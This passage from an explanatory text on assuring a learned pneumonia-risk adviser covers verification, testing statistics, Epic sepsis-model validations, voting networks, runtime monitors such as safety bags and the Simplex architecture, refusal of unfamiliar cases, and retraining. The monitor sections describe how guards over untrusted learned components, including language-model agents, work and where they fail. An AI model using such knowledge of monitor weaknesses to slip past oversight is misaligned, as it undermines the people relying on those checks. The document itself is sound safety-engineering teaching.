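Verifiers are complicated programs and can be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. One entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as proven when extensive sampling finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", so they are not proofs. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was written largely by an AI coding assistant over two months. A hospital should find out which method produced a proof and, for an important constraint, repeat the proof with an independently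 written tool.

Rounding is a further difficulty because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. A computer rounds every result, and the outcome can depend on the order of operations. Ladner and colleagues therefore fixed the software versions used to check counterexamples, and put counterexamples that fell short of violating a property by at most 0.0001 in a separate category. They acknowledge that this does not settle cases very close to a boundary. The adviser's engineers can deal with most of the problem by proving slightly more than they need. For example, if a predicted risk below 10% counts as low, they can prove that the prediction is at least 10.1% for everyone with low blood pressure.

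### Training under constraints

A builder can choose a training method that guarantees a constraint instead of checking it after training. S2, which requires that risk never falls as a vital sign worsens, is a good candidate because it is easy to enforce in several kinds of model.

In logistic regression, the program codes each vital sign so that a higher number is worse, and allows no negative weights. Temperature needs two inputs, degrees above the normal range and degrees below it.

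A program that builds an ensemble of trees rejects any split on blood pressure that would give the side with worse pressure a lower risk score. To keep later splits from undoing this order, the program chooses a value between the two sides' scores, then keeps every later leaf on the worse side at or above that value and every later leaf on the better side at or below it. If no tree's score falls as blood pressure worsens, the sum of the trees' scores cannot fall either.

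For a neural network, the builder can require every weight on a path from a vital sign to the output to be zero or positive. Raising the vital sign then cannot lower any unit along those paths, so it cannot lower the predicted risk. With ReLU units alone, this restriction is too strong, because the risk can rise at a constant or increasing rate but never level off. Builders who need the risk to level off have to use other kinds of unit.

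A looser method adds a penalty to the training error whenever the program finds two cases that violate the constraint. This works with almost any network, but it only discourages violations, so the builder still has to run a verifier after training.

None of these versions of S2 would have prevented R2, because R2 already obeys S2. The hospital would need a further constraint that asthma never lowers the risk. The tree program would then reject the split that produced R2, because the asthma side had the lower death rate. This would leave everyone with low pressure in one high-risk leaf, as the physicians' edit did. But someone would have to think of asthma beforehand, and of related findings such as wheezing.

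A mistaken constraint also does harm. For example, a rule that risk must never fall with age could have hidden the danger to young cancer patients in the real pneumonia data.

### What a proof covers

A proof that the adviser obeys S1 covers every record that fits the engineer's description, including combinations of values that no patient has ever had. Testing can do this only when there are few attributes. But the proof doesn't show that a record matches the patient. If a nurse types 120 instead of 80, the adviser may class a patient with failing circulation as low risk without breaking S1.

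The formal version of a constraint can also differ from what the clinicians meant. Suppose the engineer writes S1 in kilopascals, as "pressure below 12", while the records use millimetres of mercury, in which the limit is 90. If he has set the solver's range for recorded pressures to 40–260, no record meets the condition, so the solver proves S1 whatever the rules are. To catch this error, he can quickly check that the solver finds a record to which S1 applies, and that the proof fails when he puts R2 back.

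Preece doubted that builders could often be sure a formal specification stated users' needs completely and correctly. He also found no data on how many faults formal proof catches in expert systems. The case for formal proof rests on logic and on examples like these, while at least some experiments support the simpler checking tools.

R1 classes the woman on chemotherapy whose readings are normal as low risk, and even a correct proof of S1 to S3 does not prevent this. If a clinician adds the constraint that the adviser must never class a patient with a weakened immune system as low risk, the solver will immediately return a patient like her as a counterexample.

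## Testing and the confidence it can give

A test on real patients may reveal dangerous cases that nobody thought of when writing the constraints, and it can show how often the adviser goes wrong. A hospital's conclusions from a test should depend on the number of cases and how they were chosen. Builders of early expert systems often gave little thought to either.

### Two early evaluations

Rushby reports that Mycin's evaluation used only 10 test cases. He also describes R1 (unrelated to the adviser's rule R1), a program that configured orders for VAX computers. Its acceptance plan called for 12 experts to check its configurations for 50 orders. The developers would then correct the faults and repeat the check every three weeks with 50 new orders. In practice, they used only the 10 most recent orders in each round. After five rounds, they judged the program expert enough for routine use.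 A year later, a person was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them.

Rushby names several faults in this process. Many of the orders were trivial, and nobody had looked for difficult ones on which the program might fail. The experts disagreed about the right configurations, so the team had no clear standard to test against. The program's eventual users took too little part. When someone finally asked the technicians who assembled the computers, they explained which parts of the task mattered.

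The team also treated development tests as an acceptance test. They corrected the program after each round, so the version that passed the last round had been tested on only that round's 10 new orders. Even a perfect score on those would have shown little, because a program that gets a quarter of its orders wrong has a 6% chance of getting 10 in a row right.

In Rushby's view, tests this small seemed designed to show that a system could perform like an expert, not to find out how often it performed badly. Some statistical methods have the same weakness. Rushby describes a proposal by O'Keefe to record the difference between the system's answer and the expert's in each of n cases, then calculate the interval

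mean difference ± t × (standard deviation of the differences) / √n

where t depends on n and on the confidence required. If the interval contains zero, the system's performance may be acceptable. But the interval is wider when there are fewer cases, so a system can pass more easily if its builders test it less. Large errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the mean. In a safety test, scarce evidence should make it harder to pass.

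### A test plan for the adviser

The hospital first has to define a failure. Suppose it asks three physicians to read each patient's full record without seeing the adviser's answer, and counts a failure whenever the adviser rates a patient low-risk but at least two of the physicians would refuse to send that patient home. It cannot judge by deaths and survival alone, because some low-risk patients die unexpectedly however good the advice is, and others may survive only because they were in a hospital bed. The hospital should allow plenty of time for the judging, since in an early evaluation of Mycin a year passed before all the experts had returned their booklets.

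The test itself has six parts:

1. Set aside patients whom neither the learning algorithm nor the developers have seen, and use them only when the rules are final. If someone was in hospital twice, keep both stays on the same side of the split.
2. Draw the main test cases at random from the operational profile, meaning the kinds of case the adviser will meet in use and how often each occurs. Pneumonia patients from a full year would be a good source, as long as they include people whom doctors sent home.
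3. Add rare and hard cases. Physicians can write records for kinds of patient missing from the data, such as someone on chemotherapy with normal readings.
4. Make sure that every rule fires in at least one case and does not fire in at least one other.
5. Change each record slightly and compare the answers.
6. Repeat the test on patients from another hospital.

The hospital should report results on hard cases separately. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish testing that looks for as many errors as possible from testing that estimates how often errors will occur. Suppose the adviser fails in 1% of ordinary cases and 30% of hard ones, and 1% of real patients are hard cases. Its failure rate in use would be about 1.3%. If hard cases made up a fifth of the test, the combined failure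 rate in the test would be 6.8%, which would greatly overstate the rate in use.

Rushby wrote that testing must, at a minimum, make every rule fire. This is a weak check on learned rules. Three patients would be enough to fire all three of the adviser's rules, and R2 would probably appear correct, since 29 of its 30 patients survived. Rushby also recommended repeating each test with every method the inference engine offers for choosing among matching rules.

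Testers can learn more from each expensive case by making small changes to its inputs. If R1's cut-off is 85, the adviser will class a patient without asthma as high risk at a pressure of 84 and as low risk at 86. This jump gives a physician a reason to examine the cut-off, but it doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. Rushby warned that the method favours systems whose answers change gradually, even though some similar symptoms call for very different diagnoses.

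To save the experts' time, he suggested comparing the system with a simple linear equation. Experts would judge every case where the two disagreed, but only a sample of those where they agreed. This is risky when both have learned from the same records. In the pneumonia project, logistic regression and the rule learner both associated asthma with lower risk, so this screening would have treated some of the most dangerous answers as probably correct.

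### A sepsis model on outside data

Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released the first version in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

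*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) found that, at standard alert thresholds, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, in a hospital with 2,552 sepsis cases, as in the 2021 study, the model would raise about 7,000 alerts, about 840 of them correct, and miss about 1,700 cases.

Part of the gap came from a disagreement about how to define sepsis, which Epic had identified from billing codes. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that this definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection.

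Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined AUC of 0.65 from three studies with 922,754 cases.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It did better than the old version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold at the level that caught 60% of its sepsis cases in the study.

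| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last column shows patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic considers the model's scores unreliable at that stage, so the researchers excluded these patients. The accuracy reported for Michigan therefore leaves out nearly a third of its sepsis cases.

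The result also depends on whether the researchers judge whole patient visits or individual scores, which the model calculates every 15 minutes. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 for whole visits. When the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC was 0.75, and only 2% of the scores above the threshold were correct. Nurses who respond to every high score would find the model much less useful than they would expect from the first figure.

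Epic has improved the model, but it reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the original version. The new study began after the model was in use, so the model's alerts may have led doctors to order more of the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem but found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis.

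### What a test without failures can show

Suppose the adviser completes a test without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the n test cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the hospital needs enough cases to bring this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

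| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would get through 2,995 cases without a failure at most 5% of the time. If one failure occurs, the hospital needs about 4,740 cases in total to make the same claim. But if the developers then correct the fault, the count has to start again because they have a new version.

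If the invented hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients a year, it needs three years to collect 2,995 cases, and the bound applies only to its patients as a whole. Just 30 patients a year have both asthma and low blood pressure, so the hospital would need about 100 years to collect enough cases to make the same claim about them.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample from the operational profile, that the judges recognise every failure, and that neither the system nor its surroundings will change. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider these conditions very demanding even for a failure rate of one in 1,000.

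Learned systems can easily break the assumptions that testing relies on. The mix of patients differed at each hospital that used the Epic sepsis model, and the model's developer and critics disagreed about which patients had sepsis. The 38,455 stays in the 2021 study included repeat stays, and cases from one person are not independent. Developers may retrain a model after the test. Doctors may also change whom they admit because of the model's advice, which would make next year's patients different from those in the test.

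A learning program can easily produce many candidate models, and choosing between them creates a further problem. Suppose a hospital tests 20 unsafe models, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the hospital picks a model that passes and reports its perfect score, it repeats the VAX team's mistake of using a development test for acceptance. It needs to test the chosen model on a fresh set of cases.

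### The evidence behind R2

The same reasoning works for a single rule. R2 classes asthmatics with low blood pressure as low risk because 1 of the 30 in the records died. To find the highest death rate p that is reasonably consistent with this result, we set the probability of at most one death among 30 patients to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ + 30p(1 − p)²⁹ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 14.9%, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that the true death rate is below 14.9%, even though the recorded rate is 3.3%. That limit is higher than the average death rate of 10%, which is also the hospital's threshold for high risk. If the true rate were exactly 10%, one death or none would occur about 18% of the time. The records show that these patients died less often than others with low pressure, but not that their risk was low.

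By comparison, R1 rests on 40 deaths among 800 patients, which gives an upper bound of about 6.5%. The reviewers' summary of R2 listed its support and exceptions, but it would be more useful if it also included the rule's upper bound. A physician who sees "3.3%, but possibly as high as 14.9%" is less likely to mistake a small sample for a safe group.

Even 14.9% is too optimistic, because the calculation assumes someone chose the rule before looking at the data. ID3 selected R2's conditions because they separated deaths from survivors in these same records, and such a search favours groups that happened to do well. The hospital should recalculate the bound using records from patients who were not in the training data.

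Data on more patients would reduce the uncertainty. With 3 deaths among 90 patients, the upper bound would be 8.4%, and R2 would meet the hospital's threshold. But the bound would still apply only to patients treated as before.

### Networks that vote

If testing can't show that one network is reliable enough, a builder can train several and take the majority answer. Software engineers had already tried this with ordinary programs, asking separate teams to write each version. The method works best when the versions fail on different inputs, but the teams tended to make similar mistakes.

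Suppose three networks each get 2% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together in

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

of cases, so voting makes errors about 17 times rarer. But if 1% of cases mislead all three networks, and each makes the rest of its errors independently, the majority will be wrong in about 1% of cases. Voting then removes only about half of the errors.

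Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, examined how to make networks fail on different cases. They trained networks on simulated data from a ship's diesel engine to recognise two combustion faults and normal running, then measured the correlation between the errors of each pair. A correlation of 1 means the networks fail on the same cases, and a value near 0 means their errors are unrelated.

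| What differed between the networks | Correlation of their errors |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Training cases, all with pressure data | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| Measurements used (pressure, temperature or both) | Within 0.05 of zero for three quarters of pairs |

Changing the starting weights is the easiest way to produce more networks, but the resulting networks were almost copies of one another. Training networks on different measurements worked much better. When only one kind of measurement was available, Sharkey and Sharkey transformed the inputs in different ways, trained a network on each version and chose those whose errors did not overlap. In *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, Partridge and Yates also recommended training more networks than necessary and choosing the best subset.

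Sharkey and Sharkey trained three networks on different measurements, and their majority vote was right in every case on two test sets, one of 314 cases and one of 100. But they had chosen the networks because no two failed on the same case in the larger set, which guaranteed a perfect vote there. Only the other 100 cases were new, and they support no tighter upper bound on the failure rate than 3%. A single network trained on pressure data was already right in 98.3% of cases on average, which gives it about a 19% chance of getting 100 in a row right. The low correlations between the networks are more convincing evidence than the perfect score, though Sharkey and Sharkey point out that any measure of diversity depends on the test set.

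Diversity in the networks' inputs would not protect the adviser from R2's error. One network could use vital signs, another blood tests and a third X-ray images, but all three would learn from the same record of who died. If asthmatics survived because of intensive care, each network could learn to class them as low risk, and the vote might be unanimous. Builders also need to vary the source of the correct answers, for example by training one network on physicians' judgements of who needs a bed.

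### Reliability models and the limits of testing

In a 1996 thesis for the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, Paven, in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, found no established method for verifying and validating systems that contained neural networks. Researchers have since developed statistical models of their reliability. Dong and colleagues estimate the probability that a network misclassifies the next random input. In simplified form, they divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

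probability of misclassification = Σ (share of cases in the cell) × (misclassification rate in the cell)

The shares come from the operational profile, and the rate in each cell comes from robustness tests, which measure the proportion of slightly altered inputs the network gets wrong.

Suppose the adviser's X-ray network misreads 0.2% of images from a fixed scanner and 8% of those from a portable one. At a hospital that takes 5% of its images with the portable scanner, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.59%. At a hospital that takes 30% of its images that way, the same network has an error rate of 2.5%. The model shows how the overall error rate depends on the share of portable images, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

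The method also gets more out of each labelled case, because one correctly labelled image provides evidence about many similar ones. This assumes that all inputs within a small enough distance of each other have the same correct answer. If the label is wrong, the error spreads to the whole cell. The number of cells is also a problem, since twelve measurements with ten ranges each produce a trillion cells, and the hospital would have no patients in nearly all of them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such models expose inherent difficulties in assessing learned components.

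Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot support very high confidence, whatever model we use to interpret the results. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is around 115,000 years, so even 1,000 copies running at once would need more than a century. They add that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. This figure follows from treating every failure rate as equally likely before the test. The chance that n more cases pass is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to one half for large n.

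Dong and colleagues do not claim to reach such rates. They aim to show that the probability of failure is below an acceptable level, so the disagreement is mainly about which systems this approach suits. It could suit the adviser if only one hospital used it. At one failure per 1,000 patients, that hospital would have about one failure a year. If 1,000 similar hospitals used the adviser, there would be about 1,000 failures a year at the same rate, and the evidence that satisfied the first hospital would no longer be enough.

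Aircraft makers reach higher confidence by combining tests with a detailed understanding of the design. Suppose engineers examine a system and are 95% sure that it has no faults. After n hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 10n hours without one is at least 96%, whatever the failure rate would be if it did have faults. If the engineers had been only 50% sure, the minimum would be 60%. Most of the confidence therefore comes from the examination rather than the test.

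Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for large neural networks, so they recommend guarding these networks with simpler components. The adviser's few rules are easier to examine, and a physician's review and a solver's proof give some reason to trust them before testing begins. But nobody has measured how often rules that pass both checks are free of dangerous faults, so a hospital that claimed to be 95% sure its rules had none would be guessing.

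A hospital can also begin with a smaller claim by introducing the adviser on one ward, where it needs confidence only about the few hundred patients who will arrive in the first year. As cases accumulate without failures, it can extend the adviser to other wards, provided it keeps monitoring the results. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. They accept an objection from Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, that the earliest users bear the greatest risk, but they consider the approach ethical as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage. The hospital must therefore have good grounds for trusting the adviser before it advises on its first patient.

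## Guarding the system in use and updating its knowledge

A hospital doesn't have to trust every rule in the adviser if another component can stop dangerous answers. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend treating learned components as untrusted black boxes and guarding them from outside while they run. Such a guard, called a runtime monitor, can be much simpler than the component it guards, just as checking an aircraft's trim was simpler than planning its load.

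### The safety bag in a railway interlocking

The safety bag is an early form of monitor. The international electrical standards body IEC (2000) defines it as an external monitor that runs on an independent computer and follows a different specification from the main program. It ensures that the main computer's actions are safe, though not necessarily correct. If the main computer is about to enter a hazardous state, either it or the safety bag must return the system to a safe state.

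The best-known example is Elektra, an Austrian railway interlocking, which sets points and signals to prevent collisions. Its first channel, a conventional program, works out which points to move and which signals to clear. The second channel is a safety bag that checks each command against safety rules before it takes effect. One such rule might allow a signal to turn green only if the whole route is clear and its points are locked. The safety bag would let the first channel send a train to the wrong platform, as long as the route was safe.

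The safety bag is itself an expert system. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype with about 100 to 200 safety assertions written as if-then rules. According to *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995), the first Elektra system began operating in 1989, and about 15 were in use by 1995. Thales' *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* still lists an Elektra product with two different software channels.

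The two channels differed in purpose, specification and programming language, so a mistake in one was unlikely to reappear in the other. Elektra also ran three copies of its computers, but these protected mainly against hardware failures, since every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose backup navigation unit ran the same software as the active one. When the active unit failed, the backup had already shut down for the same reason.

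Different programs can still depend on the same data. Any railway interlocking needs data on where the trains are, and if both channels rely on a sensor that misses a train, both may treat an occupied track as clear.

### Switching to a simple fallback

An interlocking can usually make trains safe by stopping them, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup controller to take over when a monitor blocks the main one. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha, provides this backup. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control.

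The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a learned program drives a delivery robot at 10 metres per second, and the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The robot needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the robot may travel another 5 metres before braking starts, so the monitor must switch if it detects an obstacle within 15 metres. The margin has to be larger if the learned program can accelerate between checks.

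*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not have to do everything the learned one does. The robot's fallback only has to brake, which makes it easier to verify and less likely to share the learned program's mistakes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that the monitor may return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

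Recent projects apply the same separation to language models and other learned agents. In *GURU*, a rules engine decides between learned agents and verified programs, a role similar to that of Elektra's rules. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes an action for an industrial plant and an independent evaluator decides whether it is admissible. As a benchmark, *ADMITBench* does not offer the guarantees of a verified monitor.

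### A monitor for the pneumonia adviser

The invented hospital can build a monitor from S1, which forbids a low class for patients with low blood pressure, and S3, which forbids any class when a required measurement is missing. Before the doctor sees an answer, the monitor applies three steps:

1. If a required measurement is missing, display "no class".
2. If systolic pressure is below 90 and the adviser's class is low, block the answer and ask a doctor to decide without it.
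3. Otherwise, display the adviser's class.

Suppose the adviser still uses its learned rules R1 to R3, and its inference engine treats a missing blood pressure as normal.

| Patient | Adviser's class | Monitor's action |
|---|---|---|
| Asthmatic with a pressure of 80 | Low | Blocks the answer (S1) |
| Pressure not measured | Low | Displays "no class" (S3) |
| Pressure of 80, typed as 120 | Low | Displays "low" |
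| Pressure of 120, very fast breathing and low oxygen | Low | Displays "low" |
| Pressure of 120, on chemotherapy | Low | Displays "low" |

The last three patients may all be in great danger. The monitor cannot detect the typing error because it reads the same record as the adviser, and neither S1 nor S3 mentions breathing, oxygen or the immune system.

On the hospital's 1,000 recorded patients, the monitor would block the 30 answers that came from R2, the rule for asthmatics with low blood pressure. The adviser had classed 41 of the patients who died as low risk, and the monitor would stop only one of these errors, because the other 40 patients did not have low blood pressure. This count understates the monitor's benefit, because the asthmatics' recorded outcomes reflect the care they received in hospital. Still, a monitor can enforce its constraints perfectly and let most of the adviser's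 errors through.

The hospital could add constraints on breathing and oxygen. Each would catch more errors but also block more harmless answers, and a monitor with dozens of constraints would need almost as much review as the adviser. A monitor can also check S2 (a worse vital sign never lowers the class). To do this, it gives the adviser a copy of the record with one sign made worse and compares the new answer with the original.

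The X-ray network is harder to guard because it has no such simple constraints. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for perception may itself need machine learning, as long as the guard differs from the component it checks.

### How much a monitor reduces the risk

The adviser and its monitor may fail on the same cases, as networks that vote may, so we cannot simply multiply their failure rates to find how often both fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2009) explain in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that this happens because some cases are harder than others.

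Their solution is to make the monitor so simple that it may have no faults at all. Engineers then estimate the probability P that it has any fault, and assume pessimistically that a faulty monitor misses every violation. If F is the rate at which the main component violates a constraint, and M is the rate of failures caused by parts that both share, then

rate of undetected violations ≤ M + F × P

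The formula also assumes that the engineers' uncertainty about F is unrelated to their uncertainty about P. Littlewood and Rushby consider this plausible for two such different components.

The adviser violates S1 for 30 patients in 1,000, so F = 0.03. If the engineers put P at 0.001, then F × P is 3 in 100,000. But if typing errors hide low blood pressure in one patient in 1,000, M is more than 30 times F × P. The hospital would then gain much more from having the monitor read blood pressure directly from the measuring device than from proving the monitor's code again.

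A monitor also needs to check the right thing, and its warning has to reach people. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 on which two engines stopped in 2005 because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge worked out the right pumping commands but could not send them. A backup system should have warned the crew, but the display did not show its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Checking the fuel level in each engine's tank could have caught the problem, while checking whether the software met its own requirements would have missed it.

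False alarms can be dangerous too. On an Airbus A300 in 1997, a monitor wrongly reported an electrical fault and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instruments while they were recovering from a series of stalls. A false alarm from the adviser's monitor takes up only a doctor's time and perhaps a hospital bed, so the hospital can tolerate many more of them.

### Refusing unfamiliar cases

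The adviser can also decline to answer when a patient is unlike those it learned from. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that neural networks, in particular, are usually unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. The adviser can refuse when a reading lies outside the recorded range, or when too few recorded patients had similar readings.

Some systems instead give no classification when their confidence is low, but this would not help with R2. R2's patients have the lowest predicted death rate, so the adviser is most confident about calling them low-risk. A program that required at least 50 similar cases would not classify them, because the records contain only 30.

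Engineers measure refusal by two figures:

- coverage = cases answered / all cases
- error among answered cases = wrong answers / cases answered

If the system refuses to answer for patients to whom R2 applies, it answers 97% of cases. The error rate among those cases rises from 15.2% to 15.6% because, according to the records, R2 is nearly always right. A hospital that judged refusal by the error rate alone would reject a useful safeguard.

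It should also test the adviser on kinds of patients missing from the training data, and measure how many it refuses. Suppose it refuses 90% of unfamiliar patients and 10% of ordinary ones. If 10 of every 1,000 patients are unfamiliar, it will refuse 9 of them along with 99 ordinary patients. Doctors may start to ignore the refusals, because 11 of every 12 will be for patients the adviser could have classified. The 90% figure also depends on which unfamiliar patients the testers thought to include.

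The woman on chemotherapy would still get a low class, because the record has no column for immune status and hers looks like those of hundreds of other patients.

### Whether doctors catch the remaining errors

When a monitor flags a hard case or the system refuses to answer, the case goes to a doctor, who also has to catch any wrong answers that get through. Rueß and Burton list falling back on a human operator among the uncertainties of AI systems, and recent evidence supports their concern.

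In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and to evaluate its advice critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for those who received correct advice, so their training did not lead them to reject all the flawed advice. The trial had no group without advice, so it does not show whether these doctors would have done better alone.

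The EduPanel experts also missed many planted errors, but they seldom adopted the AI's ratings. A hospital therefore needs to measure both how often doctors notice an error and how often they follow it.

Long use of a system may also weaken the skills people need to supervise it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. Doctors working without the AI found a precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed.

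If the adviser's screen says "safety checked" beside a low class, a doctor may become less careful, although the monitor has checked only that the measurements are present and the blood pressure is not low. The screen should name those checks. The hospital can also test its doctors on simulated cases in which the adviser is wrong, including some errors that the monitor does not cover.

### Adding exceptions with ripple-down rules

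When a doctor finds an error, someone has to correct the knowledge base without damaging the rest of it. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen proposed ripple-down rules for this in 1988, after maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. They argued that an expert's stated reason justifies a conclusion in a particular case and may not hold in every context. A new rule should therefore apply only where the old one went wrong.

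Suppose the doctor finds that R1 has classed the woman on chemotherapy as low risk. She leaves R1 as it is and adds an exception:

- If blood pressure is not low, then the risk class is low,
  - except if the patient has a weakened immune system, then the risk class is high.

The system keeps the case that prompted each rule, known as a cornerstone case. The cornerstone case for R1 might be a 50-year-old man with normal blood pressure and a healthy immune system. The program shows the doctor how he differs from the new patient, a 71-year-old woman. The doctor's exception must apply to the woman but not to the man, so she can use "weakened immune system" but not "blood pressure is normal", which is also true of him. The woman's case then becomes the cornerstone case for the new rule.

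A correction made this way can change the class only of patients whom R1 would have classed as low risk and who meet the new condition. Answers from the other rules stay the same. The doctor can add the exception in minutes without understanding the whole knowledge base.

But the test can only catch errors that the stored cases expose. If the doctor had chosen "over 70" as the exception, it would also have passed, because the man is 50. The adviser would then have classed everyone over 70 as high risk until someone questioned its answer for a healthy 75-year-old. The knowledge base can also become repetitive, because an exception that applies under several rules has to be added to each. Finally, the method depends on people noticing errors, and the hospital may never hear about an asthmatic who is sent home under R2 and dies there.

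### Retraining and regression tests

Retraining on all the data can improve many rules at once, but it may also change some that nobody meant to change. Suppose the physicians have replaced R2 and R3 with the rule that low pressure means high risk. A year later, an engineer adds new patients to the records and reruns the same algorithm. If the new patients resemble the old ones, the algorithm will learn R2 again, because the physicians' edit is not part of its input.

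The retrained adviser would look like an improvement because R2 raises accuracy on the recorded patients. The monitor can also help preserve the misleading pattern. If it blocks R2's answers and doctors give those asthmatics intensive care, most will survive, and next year's records will again associate asthma with low risk.

To catch such changes, engineers use regression tests, which compare the old and new answers case by case, as after a physician's edit. The test set should include the cases behind past corrections, such as an asthmatic with low blood pressure. A random sample of 200 cases has an 87% chance of including at least one patient from a group that makes up 1% of the total, but only an 18% chance for a group that makes up 0.1%. Because the sample can miss small groups, the hospital should also repeat the proofs of S1 to S3 after each retraining.

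Ripple-down rules suit occasional corrections that an expert can explain. Retraining is better when many patterns have changed or there are too many exceptions to follow. A hospital can combine the two by treating the physicians' edits as fixed constraints on the learning algorithm and adding the cornerstone cases to the regression tests. It can also run the new version in the background for a few weeks before anyone sees its answers. The Simplex architecture originally had a similar purpose, which was to test new controllers and update them while a safe one stood ready.

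### Detecting shifts in the data

Even if nobody modifies the adviser, its answers may become less reliable as conditions change. The mix of patients may shift, for example during a flu epidemic. A new treatment may alter the death rate among patients with the same readings, or staff may start recording a measurement differently.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from its Epic sepsis model. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the model was raising too many false alarms.

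A change in the readings is the easiest kind to detect. In the invented hospital, 20% of patients normally have low blood pressure. In a month with 100 patients, we expect 20 such cases, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. If 32 patients have low pressure, that is three standard deviations above the expected count, which would rarely happen by chance. Staff must then check whether the patients are sicker or a new blood pressure monitor is faulty.

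Checking many measurements produces false alarms. If a hospital checks 12 unrelated measurements each month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one false alarm in about 46% of months. It can reduce false alarms by requiring a larger change to trigger an alarm, but then it will detect real changes later.

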